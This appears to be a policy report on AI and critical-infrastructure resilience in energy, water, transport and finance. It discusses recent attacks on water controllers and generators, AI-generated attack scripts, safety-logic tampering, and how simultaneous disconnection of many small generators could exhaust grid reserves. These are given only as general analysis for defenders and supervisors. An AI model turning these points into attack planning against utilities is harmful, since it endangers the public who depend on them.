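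Sharma and Pursiainen base their scheme on standards, law and earlier research, and don't test it. They present the four modes as general but focus mainly on robots and drones. They recommend running several modes together and switching between them as conditions change, which seems right, but somebody or something has to decide when to switch, under the same time pressure as the other decisions. They assign crises to people because AI may fail in situations unlike its training data. They also acknowledge that people in crises are stressed and overloaded with information, and that AI can add to the overload by producing more alerts.

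The "in command" mode resolves part of the dilemma, because people can make a decision before the emergency and let software carry it out. Relay settings have always worked like this. At the water utility, managers and engineers could agree in advance that the analyst on duty may cut the office link after confirming an unknown login on the gateway. This would remove the two phone calls, as in the last column of the response table, but a person would still do the validation. The managers could also let software cut the link when two independent detectors agree, but they would have to accept 36 mistaken cuts a year.

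An action suits this treatment if the plant can continue safely without whatever it disconnects, if staff can reverse it quickly, and if an attacker would gain little by triggering it. Cutting the link to the office network meets all three conditions, but stopping the pumps fails at least the third. A grid operator has fewer suitable actions than a water utility because a grid has no simple safe state.

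Cutting the link may also come too late. If an attacker has already left a program running inside the plant network, the program can keep working without an outside connection. Staff would then have to find it, which takes judgement and probably hours.

Decisions made in advance also go out of date. If a contractor comes to depend on the link, or a new pump needs data from outside, an action that was harmless when the managers approved it is no longer harmless. The utility has to practise the actions on the list and review the list whenever the plant changes. Spain's power stations had automatic responses programmed long before the blackout, but many of the protection settings did not match the requirements that day.

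## What is different in energy and water?

A power company generally has less time than a water utility before an attack does harm, because power stations have to generate electricity at almost the moment customers use it, while a water utility can draw on a full tank for hours. But a large power company has specialist staff and mandatory security rules, whereas a small town's water may depend on two or three people.

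### After a sudden loss

A power grid runs at a nearly constant frequency, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, as long as generation matches demand. When a power station disconnects, the spinning generators that remain make up the missing energy from their own motion, so they slow down. At first, the frequency falls at this rate, in hertz per second:

(*f* × *P*) / (2 × *E*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the lost power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a 50-hertz grid has 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy.

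| What disconnects | Initial fall in frequency | Time to fall by half a hertz if nothing responds |
|---|---|---|
| One 20-megawatt plant | 0.004 hertz per second | 2 minutes |
| Fifty 20-megawatt plants together, or one 1,000-megawatt station | 0.21 hertz per second | 2.4 seconds |

When a power plant disconnects, other generators and batteries respond automatically, and operators keep enough power in reserve to cover the loss of the largest single source. Losing one small plant therefore has little effect. If the largest source supplies 1,000 megawatts, however, fifty small plants that together supply the same amount could use up the whole reserve by disconnecting at once. The planning rule works because separate plants rarely fail at the same moment by accident, but an attacker with access to all fifty could disconnect them together.

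Gas operators have more time to respond to a failure than electricity operators. A pipeline holds a lot of compressed gas, so customers can often keep drawing on it for hours after a compressor stops. But if a local network loses pressure, recovery is slow because technicians have to visit each home to make sure appliances relight safely. The gas and electricity systems also depend on each other, since gas-fired power stations need pressure in the pipeline and some compressors run on electricity.

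Water has the simplest fallback. If an attacker locks the utility out of the controller at a pumping station, a technician can drive there and run the pump by hand. This works well when one controller fails, but much less well when an attacker disables all of them at once. Suppose a utility has 30 stations, each tank holds five hours' supply, and each visit takes an hour, including the drive. Two crews could reach only ten stations before the other tanks ran dry. They would also have to return to each one to switch off the pump before its tank overfilled.

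If a water tank empties, the pipes it feeds can lose pressure, and untreated groundwater may seep in. The utility may then have to tell customers to boil their water, even after the pumps restart.

Wrong chemical doses are harder to notice because the pressure stays normal, but the size of the equipment can limit the harm. If 100 cubic metres of water pass the dosing point every hour, a pump that delivers at most 400 grams of chlorine an hour can't raise the concentration above 4 milligrams per litre, whatever command the controller receives. That is the US limit for chlorine in drinking water, as a yearly average. But an attacker who also cut the flow to 25 cubic metres an hour could reach 16 milligrams per litre, so engineers have to calculate the worst combination of dosing rate and flow.

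### Who runs the systems, and under what rules

NERC's standards are mandatory for the North American high-voltage grid. They set security rules for patches and configurations, and they require companies to staff real-time control desks with certified operators. US water utilities have no equivalent set of security standards. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports growing support for stricter oversight and more money for utilities after the attacks of summer 2026.

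The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. Because the systems are separate, a failure in one town usually can't spread through the pipes to the next. But towns that share no pipes may still share a contractor, which can expose them to a common-mode failure. A July 2026 notice from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation and Environmental Protection Agency, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, warns that several of the water utilities attacked had similar network set-ups provided by third parties, which may let attackers repeat a success from one customer to the next.

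Small utilities were among those hit, according to the National Rural Water Association and CISA's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*. CISA warned that the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes, including through undocumented cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed. Such a modem can expose a controller to the public internet even if the utility has a well-designed firewall.

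Small electricity sites are also regulated more lightly. When a cyberattack shut down a small British gas-turbine plant in July 2026, a government source told *The Telegraph* that the site was "nowhere near" the size at which generators must legally report such activity. The source called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", according to Business Today's *Landmark hit*. Think Digital Partners' *UK unveils cyber strategy to protect energy infrastructure as threats intensify* (2026) reports that the British government and the energy regulator, Ofgem, are exploring baseline security requirements for all licensed energy operators. Many small generators in Britain don't need a licence, so the requirements might not apply to plants like this one.

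A threshold based on the size of each site makes sense for accidents, but for attacks regulators also need to know how many sites share a weakness. Fifty plants below the threshold can together matter as much as one large station above it.

### Four attacks on dams, grids and water utilities

The table covers four recent incidents in which attackers disrupted energy or water equipment or tried to.

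| Incident | Effect | Reported way in | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dam in western Norway, April 2025 | A valve stayed open for four hours | Weak credentials on an internet-connected control panel | None reported |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Attempted disruption of the energy system through distributed sites | Not given in the British grid operator's brief account | Not addressed in that account |
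| US water and wastewater utilities, from July 2026 | Lost pressure, flooding, and loss of monitoring and control | Controllers exposed to the internet | No public attribution to AI |
| British gas-turbine plant, July 2026 | Four days offline | Not public | No public attribution to AI |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Norway's security services attributed the dam attack to pro-Russian hackers and that nobody was hurt. The attackers apparently needed little more than access to a panel that could open a valve.

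NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, says the attackers in Poland tried to disrupt energy systems by targeting distributed energy resources, which are small, scattered equipment such as solar farms and batteries. It cites Poland's national cyber response team and uses the case to argue that security has to be part of the energy sector's transformation. The target fits the arithmetic above, because attackers who can't reach a large power station may be able to reach many small ones.

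The US water attacks are the best documented in official sources. The FBI and EPA had reports from utilities in at least seven states within three days of the first incidents on 27 July. The attackers locked operators out of two Rockwell Automation controller models. At least one organisation found unexplained differences in its controllers' programs at several sites. The harm to each utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

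In Minnesota, the attacks reached more than 30 municipal water systems in one week, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities* reports that the treatment plant in Braham, one of the affected towns, temporarily went offline. State officials said the attacks did not affect the safety of drinking water.

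CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states that attackers had targeted in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that, in the agency's view, none of the attacks caused significant disruption. But CISA had also reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. People who had to boil their water might reasonably consider the disruption significant, though the attacks fell far short of leaving a region without water.

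TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells industrial security, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. More than 30 Minnesota utilities in a week is a lot by that standard, although the figures aren't directly comparable, since some of those utilities may have had no physical effects and Waterfall may count a whole campaign as one attack.

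Officials have confirmed very little about the British plant. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) quotes the energy minister, Michael Shanks, as saying that a cyber incident affected a "small-scale energy generator". According to The Jerusalem Post, he did not say who was responsible, or when or where it happened. The date, the four-day shutdown and the link to Iran come from newspapers. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* raises the possibility of repeated attacks on small generators. That concern is justified, but nobody outside the investigation can say how many other plants have the same weakness without knowing how the attackers got in.

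The lack of public attribution to AI is only weak evidence that attackers didn't use it. A controller with a changed password looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the tool that changed it. Investigators could describe the AI's role at Monterrey because they recovered the attacker's scripts, which is unusual.

### What AI would have added

AI probably wasn't necessary in these incidents. Guessing a weak password at the Norwegian dam took no expertise, and ordinary scanning services can find controllers on the internet. Bill Wright, head of government affairs at the data-storage company Everpure, told MeriTalk that exposed controllers and default credentials "may have been enough" in Minnesota. Utilities had also been warned on 7 April, when EPA (2026) announced a joint advisory about Iranian-affiliated attacks that had already disrupted equipment at some US drinking water and wastewater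 systems.

AI would help attackers more with the variety of equipment. Water utilities have bought controllers from many makers over several decades, and a tool built for one product usually fails on another, which has limited how far a single attack can spread. The July notice described attacks on one family of Rockwell controllers. By December, Iran-linked attackers had moved from one vendor's equipment to several in a campaign against US and British targets, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026).

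Skilled people can adapt tools too, so the expansion doesn't prove that AI helped. But in August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against several series of Siemens controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists energy and water among the sectors most affected. The agencies believe the attackers are still scouting targets and testing their tools, probably to prepare for disruption. They say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools, but give no measurements.

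The targeted equipment includes some Siemens safety controllers. A safety system is useful because it is independent of the ordinary controllers, and an attacker who could reprogram both would remove that independence. *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (YAC News, 2026) cites Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, as saying that attackers tampered with safety logic and weakened alarms. YAC News is a little-known outlet, so the claim needs better confirmation. Safety logic can also sit inside an ordinary controller, where tampering with it is much easier than defeating a separate safety system.

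In November, the security company Recorded Future reported that an Iranian group known for attacking industrial controllers had started running AI tools on its own infrastructure instead of relying on personal chatbot accounts. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) describes the finding alongside an attack on French shops that October, in which attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 locations. This caused fires and food losses estimated in the tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Recorded Future thinks the Iranian group is probably part of that unit, but has not independently tied the group's infrastructure to the French attack.

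*Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) describes evidence that Iranian hackers are using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. The Israeli news site Ynet cautions that it is still unclear how much AI was used in the attacks themselves. Ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* also describes a test in which Claroty, an industrial security company, used AI to reproduce about six months of research on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes. Reproducing a result is easier than finding it, because the researchers know there is something to find and can recognise it. Still, an attacker could use AI in the same way on any published research about a controller.

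AI could also help attackers cause subtler damage. TechTarget reports that Dragos has seen several groups map the control loops inside industrial sites and steal configuration files and alarm data. A model could help them interpret that material. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries that politically motivated hackers could also use AI to learn about control loops. If she is right, a group like the one that opened the Norwegian valve might understand what a valve does before opening it.

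### The AI that utilities use themselves

Energy and water companies use AI mostly to predict or find things, and staff decide what to do with the results. NESO has used machine learning to forecast solar generation, which helps its control room decide how much other power it needs. United Utilities, a water company in north-west England, has used AI to pick out the sound of leaks in recordings from its pipes. In both cases, staff soon discover the model's errors. Solar output differs from the forecast, which costs money or uses up reserve power, or a crew digs up a road and finds no leak.

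Language models have entered more sensitive workplaces, but so far mainly to read documents. In 2024, the US power company PG&E began installing an AI tool at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant to search technical documents. In 2025, California's grid operator planned to test a language-model tool that reads outage reports for its staff. Neither tool needs to operate equipment for these tasks, so the main risk is again bad advice.

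The certification rule partly limits how far AI can go in a North American control room. A model can recommend disconnecting a line, but a certified person still has to staff the desk. That person is accountable for the decision but may not have time to check the recommendation, which is the harder problem on a grid. The US Energy Department's testbeds may help by showing where such tools fail before a utility connects them to anything important.

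AI may first get authority in security software. Bridewell, a British company that sells security services, surveyed 600 cybersecurity professionals in sectors that included energy, water, rail and finance. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* says that 36% of organisations reported using AI to automate incident response and 35% to support threat hunting. The article gives no separate figures for energy and water, and "automate" could mean anything from sorting alerts to cutting connections. At a power company, software that can cut connections might disconnect generators after a false alarm.

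Bridewell's technology chief, Martin Riley, also said that operators' biggest difficulty with industrial systems is knowing what equipment they have. He called this a data problem, not an AI problem. The undocumented modems support his point, because an AI tool monitoring a network can't detect traffic on a connection that bypasses that network.

### Where the strain is greatest

In the water sector, network separation is under the most strain. It had failed at many of the utilities hit in July 2026 before the attacks began, because their controllers were reachable from the internet. AI makes that failure more dangerous by helping attackers find more exposed devices and adapt to more kinds of controller. Slow procedures make it worse because a small utility may take months to find and remove every modem.

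Water utilities get a good deal of protection from their physical systems. Stored water gives operators time to respond, most towns have separate pipe networks, and a properly sized dosing pump limits how much chemical can be added. Many controllers also have a physical key switch that can block changes to their program, and the FBI and EPA advise operators to leave it in that position. An attacker could still cause a local outage, but these protections make a lasting regional one difficult.

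For electricity, it is less clear which assumption is under more strain. Separation seems to be weakest at small generators, where the recent attacks took place, but losing one such site does little harm. The assumption that decisions happen at human speed is probably under more strain, because an attack on many sites at once could leave operators only seconds to respond. The Iberian blackout, which no attacker caused, also left them only seconds.

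If AI makes it easier to prepare fifty intrusions and trigger them at the same time, the outcome will depend on automatic systems that engineers designed mostly to handle accidents.

Those systems still limit the harm. Reserves cover the largest single loss, and if the frequency keeps falling, automatic schemes disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Staff can also operate much of the equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. A grid operator can prepare by finding out which small generators share a controller, a remote-access service or a maintenance contractor, and holding enough reserve to cover losing them all at once.

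## What is different in transport and finance?

Transport and finance both rely on stopping for much of their protection, whereas a grid operator can't make the grid safe by switching it off. A railway can usually make its trains safe by stopping them, and a stock exchange can halt trading for a few minutes without anyone getting hurt. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and even where stopping is possible, it works very well for some failures and badly for others.

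### Trains that stop when something breaks

Railway signalling is fail-safe, meaning its likely faults put it into a safe state. The classic example is the track circuit. A small current runs through the two rails of a section of track and holds an electrical switch closed at the far end. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the rails, the current no longer reaches the switch, and the signal turns red. A dead battery or a cut wire also turns the signal red, because the equipment treats any loss of current as a train.

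A second system, the interlocking, won't clear a signal until the movable rails are locked in position and no other route conflicts. Modern interlockings run on computers, often two or three that have to agree. Engineers generally design interlockings to SIL 4, the strictest level of functional safety. The engineers can write down the rules for a junction and check that no combination of commands breaks them. They couldn't do that for a language model, so they have no basis for putting one inside the interlocking.

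A model could still help outside the interlocking, for example by suggesting a new timetable after a breakdown. The interlocking would block an unsafe route no matter who requested it. This is the same arrangement as the pressure monitor at the pumping station, and it suits railways because a stopped train is usually safe.

A fail-safe railway stops its trains when it detects a fault, so anyone who can imitate a fault can stop them. In August 2023, saboteurs in Poland halted about 20 trains by sending an emergency-stop signal over the radio. Stopped trains can also be hard to restart. When the frequency of Britain's grid dropped briefly in August 2019, dozens of trains around London shut down to protect their equipment. Many couldn't restart until a technician arrived, and some passengers waited for hours. Neither incident involved AI.

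### Aircraft that have to keep flying

An aircraft's critical systems have to keep working after a fault, so manufacturers install several flight computers. Airbus varies their hardware and software to reduce the risk that one flaw disables them all. For large airliners, regulators want any potentially catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the earlier rule of 3 divided by *p*, showing this by trials alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

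Regulators judge flight software largely by how its developers wrote and checked it. Under DO-178C, the standard that US and European authorities accept, developers of the most critical software trace every requirement to the code and all the code back to a requirement. Their tests must exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

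A neural network could pass many of these checks without serving their purpose. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a few tests can exercise nearly every line. But its behavior depends on its weights, and nobody can trace a weight to a requirement.

Certification doesn't guarantee that the requirements were right. On the Boeing 737 MAX, deterministic software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, contributing to two crashes that killed 346 people. Regulators remove one source of error when they exclude software whose variable behaviour hasn't been verified, but they still have to find mistakes in ordinary logic.

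European and US regulators have started to accommodate machine learning, within narrow limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in March 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The developer has to define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training data cover them. A camera system that helps pilots find a runway, for example, would need stated limits for distance, light and weather. The developer also has to freeze the model before approval, so it can't keep learning in flight. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for the same two kinds of system.

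The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap makes a similar distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and extending the methods as experience grows. The roadmap is a plan for developing evidence and doesn't approve any product. A fixed model avoids the unannounced updates that cause problems for a utility renting an AI assistant, but it can still be wrong in conditions missing from its training data.

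These rules protect aircraft much better than they protect the airline's other operations. In September 2025, a ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace, which supplies check-in software, forced staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports to process many passengers by hand. Flights were delayed or cancelled even though the aircraft were working. An AI agent in an airline's booking or crew-scheduling system could cause similar disruption without affecting any software that DO-178C covers.

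### When San Francisco's traffic lights went out

The United States has no equivalent of flight-software approval for self-driving cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and states such as California issue permits to operate them. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis in San Francisco with a specialised driving system and remote staff who can help a car in ambiguous situations.

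On 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out about a third of San Francisco. The times in this table come from ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) and the local news site Mission Local (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday, about 1:09 p.m. | The power failed for about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights went dark |
| Saturday afternoon and evening | Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to remote staff, and some cars stopped in the road |
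| Saturday, shortly after 7 p.m. | Waymo announced that it had suspended its service |
| Sunday morning | About 21,000 people still had no power |
| Sunday afternoon | Waymo said its cars were back on the roads |

The cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may occasionally ask a person to confirm its choice. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests arrived in a "concentrated spike", which created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the cars that got stuck.

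Remote staff who could easily handle unrelated problems can fall behind when one cause makes every car request help at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a blackout raises the number to 50, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. A real queue would eventually grow more slowly because a waiting car sends no new requests.

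Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some Waymo robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests, but lost connections might also have contributed.

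Waiting for a person is a cautious choice for one car at one junction, but many cars waiting at the same time can block ambulances and fire engines. An earthquake, flood or fire could knock out traffic lights and phone networks just when emergency vehicles need the road most. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive. He seems to be right, since Waymo had planned for a dark traffic signal, though apparently not for thousands in one day.

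Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that three days after the blackout, Waymo promised to strengthen its software for power failures. The company said it would give cars information about outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency plans. The cars should then make fewer requests, which should shorten the queue. But the change also leaves more decisions to the car, and a fix for dark signals may not help when smoke or floodwater disrupts the whole fleet.

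### Two fast failures in the stock market

Finance has little operational technology. Sharma and Pursiainen find that banks use autonomous machines mainly for jobs such as guarding branches. But financial markets stopped relying on decisions made at human speed long before frontier AI, and two expensive failures showed what has to replace them.

The first was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US regulators' investigation, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those firms traded more than 27,000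 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Futures prices then steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level.

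US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash, and people still disagree about how much each cause mattered. The selling program did damage without malfunctioning. It and the trading firms' programs followed their rules, which together created a feedback loop that nobody had designed.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of an ordinary mistake. The company had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which a setting in the new system switched on. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., that server began sending orders without registering that customers' requests had already been filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

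Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the company hadn't set these up as alerts. During the crisis, engineers made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders and so could not stop them.

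### How halts and kill switches work

Markets now use several layers of controls, some of them introduced or revised after these failures. The US versions work roughly as follows.

| Control | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order is too large, has an unreasonable price or exceeds a credit limit | Blocks the order before it reaches the exchange |
| Kill switch | A person or a preset limit | Cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones |
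| Pause in one share | The price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds | Stops trading in that share for at least five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Stops trading for 15 minutes at the first two levels, or for the rest of the day at the third |

The band for a large company's shares is typically 5% above and below their average price over the previous five minutes. The rules for bands and halts change late in the day.

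A pre-trade limit or a kill switch could have contained Knight's failure, because one company was sending the bad orders. Neither would necessarily have prevented the Flash Crash, in which many firms' orders looked reasonable on their own. The price-based halts deal with that problem by reacting to price movements, so they can work without identifying a faulty program, just as the pressure monitor can work without identifying why the pressure has risen.

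A pause helps only if people or programs use it to reconsider. In March 2020, the US market-wide halt was triggered on four days as fears about the pandemic grew, and trading resumed each time. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual securities made it hard to value funds that held many of the paused shares. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it had twice ended trading early. Investors may have rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, which would suggest that a badly chosen limit can encourage the selling it is meant to stop.

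### Would the same controls work on AI agents?

Price limits should still work if a language model places the orders, because they depend on the price, not on who or what is trading. But a trading pause would achieve less if all the agents used it to repeat the same reasoning and then tried to sell again. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded alike to the same triggers. She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

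Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI investors herd. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts simulated investors into a mutual fund that can't sell its assets quickly without a loss. If many investors withdraw early, the fund has to sell at a loss, which falls on those who stay. An investor may therefore want to withdraw just because others might.

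The team compared language models with Q-learning, a simpler method that learns by trial and error and resembles some existing trading algorithms. When the fund's assets were clearly strong or clearly weak, both kinds of investor behaved as economic theory predicts. They differed in the middle range, where theory allows either a full run on the fund or none. The Q-learning investors coordinated around a sharp cut-off, while the language models differed in their predictions of what others would do, so only some withdrew.

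This happened even though the language models had identical instructions, so using the same model doesn't guarantee the same decision. But when each received slightly different private information about the assets, as real investors might, the language models became more consistent and followed the cut-off that theory predicts. When the fund could default, the Q-learning investors learned from occasional losses to withdraw even from a sound fund. Anand and colleagues conclude that stability depends on how the AI works as well as on market conditions. Their game involves withdrawing from a fund, so it can't show how the same models would trade shares.

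The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulation closer to trading. *Project Logos* (2026) tests language models as portfolio managers in an artificial market. The partners want to compare the models with rule-based investors, find out what makes the models act alike and test possible interventions. The project was still listed as ongoing in June 2026.

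Breeden mentions a kill switch for the whole market as one possible intervention if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. It would be difficult to stop only the orders that came from those models. European rules make firms record which algorithm was responsible for an order, but two firms' algorithms could use the same language model without the records showing it. A switch that stopped every order would also block investors whose buying could have ended the fall in prices.

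Payments are a harder case than trading because they have no market price that can trigger a halt, and money can be difficult to recover once it reaches a fraudster. Stopping all payments would quickly hurt people waiting for wages or buying food. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cites the International Monetary Fund on a more basic conflict between AI's probabilistic outputs and the need for payment systems to produce predictable and legally certain results.

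A spending cap can limit what one agent does, much as a pre-trade limit restricts one trader. Suppose a bank lets each customer's shopping agent spend £200 a day. An attacker who manipulated a million of these agents could steal £200 million in a day without exceeding any customer's cap. The bank would also need a limit on unusual payments across all its agents. So far, people have mostly used AI agents to recommend purchases and then made the payments themselves, so there is time to design such a limit.

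AI agents that manage people's savings could also contribute to bank runs. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day without the help of AI agents. If millions of people told an agent to keep their money safe, one alarming report about a bank might prompt many of those agents to withdraw deposits at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar concern among outside experts, one of whom suggested that agents might drive customers' behaviour. Agents used in that way would need stronger controls, including kill switches, but a switch that keeps people from their own deposits could itself cause panic.

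### How supervisors reacted to Mythos Preview

Financial supervisors were studying AI before Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, but mainly its adoption and market behaviour. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a report on monitoring AI and its risks. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this and said it was already running scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

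Mythos Preview made cybersecurity the top priority. On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the authorities regarded frontier models as a step change in capability. They asked boards to understand the risk and firms to fix flaws faster, manage their suppliers, restrict access and practise recovery. These demands are mostly familiar, but the authorities also suggested automated defences that could match an attacker's speed.

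The Bank's July report sets out three scenarios:

- **Defenders keep up.** Firms fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, but constant patching strains their staff and causes some outages.
- **Shared suppliers fail.** Large firms defend themselves well, but an attack or shutdown at a common supplier disrupts many of them together.
- **The backlog grows.** Attackers get powerful models quickly, firms can't keep up, and the risk of a system-wide event rises.

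The Bank gives no probabilities for these scenarios. It acknowledges that government tests of frontier models did not include active defenders and so do not show that AI can reliably break into a well-defended bank. Its concern about patching depends less on whether AI can do this, because more fixes require banks to make more changes to connected systems, and some of those changes will go wrong even if no attacker appears.

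Breeden also asked in June whether important firms should be able to rebuild their core systems on empty hardware, or let another institution take over their basic functions. Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, is a precedent for the second idea. Selected branches stay open during blackouts and offer some services to other banks' customers.

Work on AI stress tests is less advanced than the warnings. In April, Breeden (2026) told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. The July report describes this work as continuing and gives no results, but it says future tests should put more weight on several firms failing at once, which tests of individual banks would miss.

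The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. It describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability than in July. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reports that Governor Andrew Bailey called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing new models before and after release. That summary includes no evidence from the Bank of an AI agent causing a financial crisis. The Bank bases its case on AI capabilities, incidents elsewhere and the financial sector's shared dependencies.

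### Supervising the companies that banks depend on

Those dependencies already include AI. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms said they used AI, and third parties supplied about a third of the uses. A bank can negotiate with its own supplier, but it can't see how many competitors would fail with it if that supplier failed. Europe and Britain have created rules to let supervisors look at the whole sector.

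| | EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | UK: critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Has applied since | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Who designates critical suppliers | The three European financial supervisory authorities | HM Treasury |
| Who oversees them | One of those authorities leads for each supplier | The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority |
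| Designations | 19 suppliers in November 2025 | None by 1 April 2026 |

Under DORA, financial firms keep a register of their technology contracts and report it to supervisors. The European authorities combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure would affect many firms. They can then inspect a critical supplier, request information and recommend changes. A supplier that won't cooperate can face daily fines, and in serious cases national authorities can make banks suspend their use of its service.

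The first EU list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing frontier models. That omission may be reasonable if banks mostly use the models through those cloud services. It would leave a gap if several banks bought directly from the same developer and came to depend on it before supervisors updated the list.

The UK regime could also cover AI suppliers. Breeden confirmed in the April letter that HM Treasury could designate one if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026, and complained that the Treasury had been slow to use its powers. In July, the Bank was still stressing the need to put the regime into operation. It also asked what standards should apply to suppliers too small to designate. The grid has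 a similar problem with small generators that matter when taken together.

Supervision can't keep a supplier's service running. Milliken and Seers report that, after outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, the Bank warned firms against relying on a single provider of critical software. A bank can sign a second contract, but to switch to another AI model in an emergency, it would also need to have tested its instructions and limits with that model beforehand.

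### What other sectors could copy

In transport, the assumption of bounded behaviour is under the most strain, mainly on the roads. Railways and aircraft largely preserve it by keeping unverified behaviour out of their critical controls. Robotaxis already carry passengers using software that nobody can verify will stay within bounds, and their operators use people to cover some of the uncertainty. Waymo's backlog showed that this helps little when the whole fleet needs people at once.

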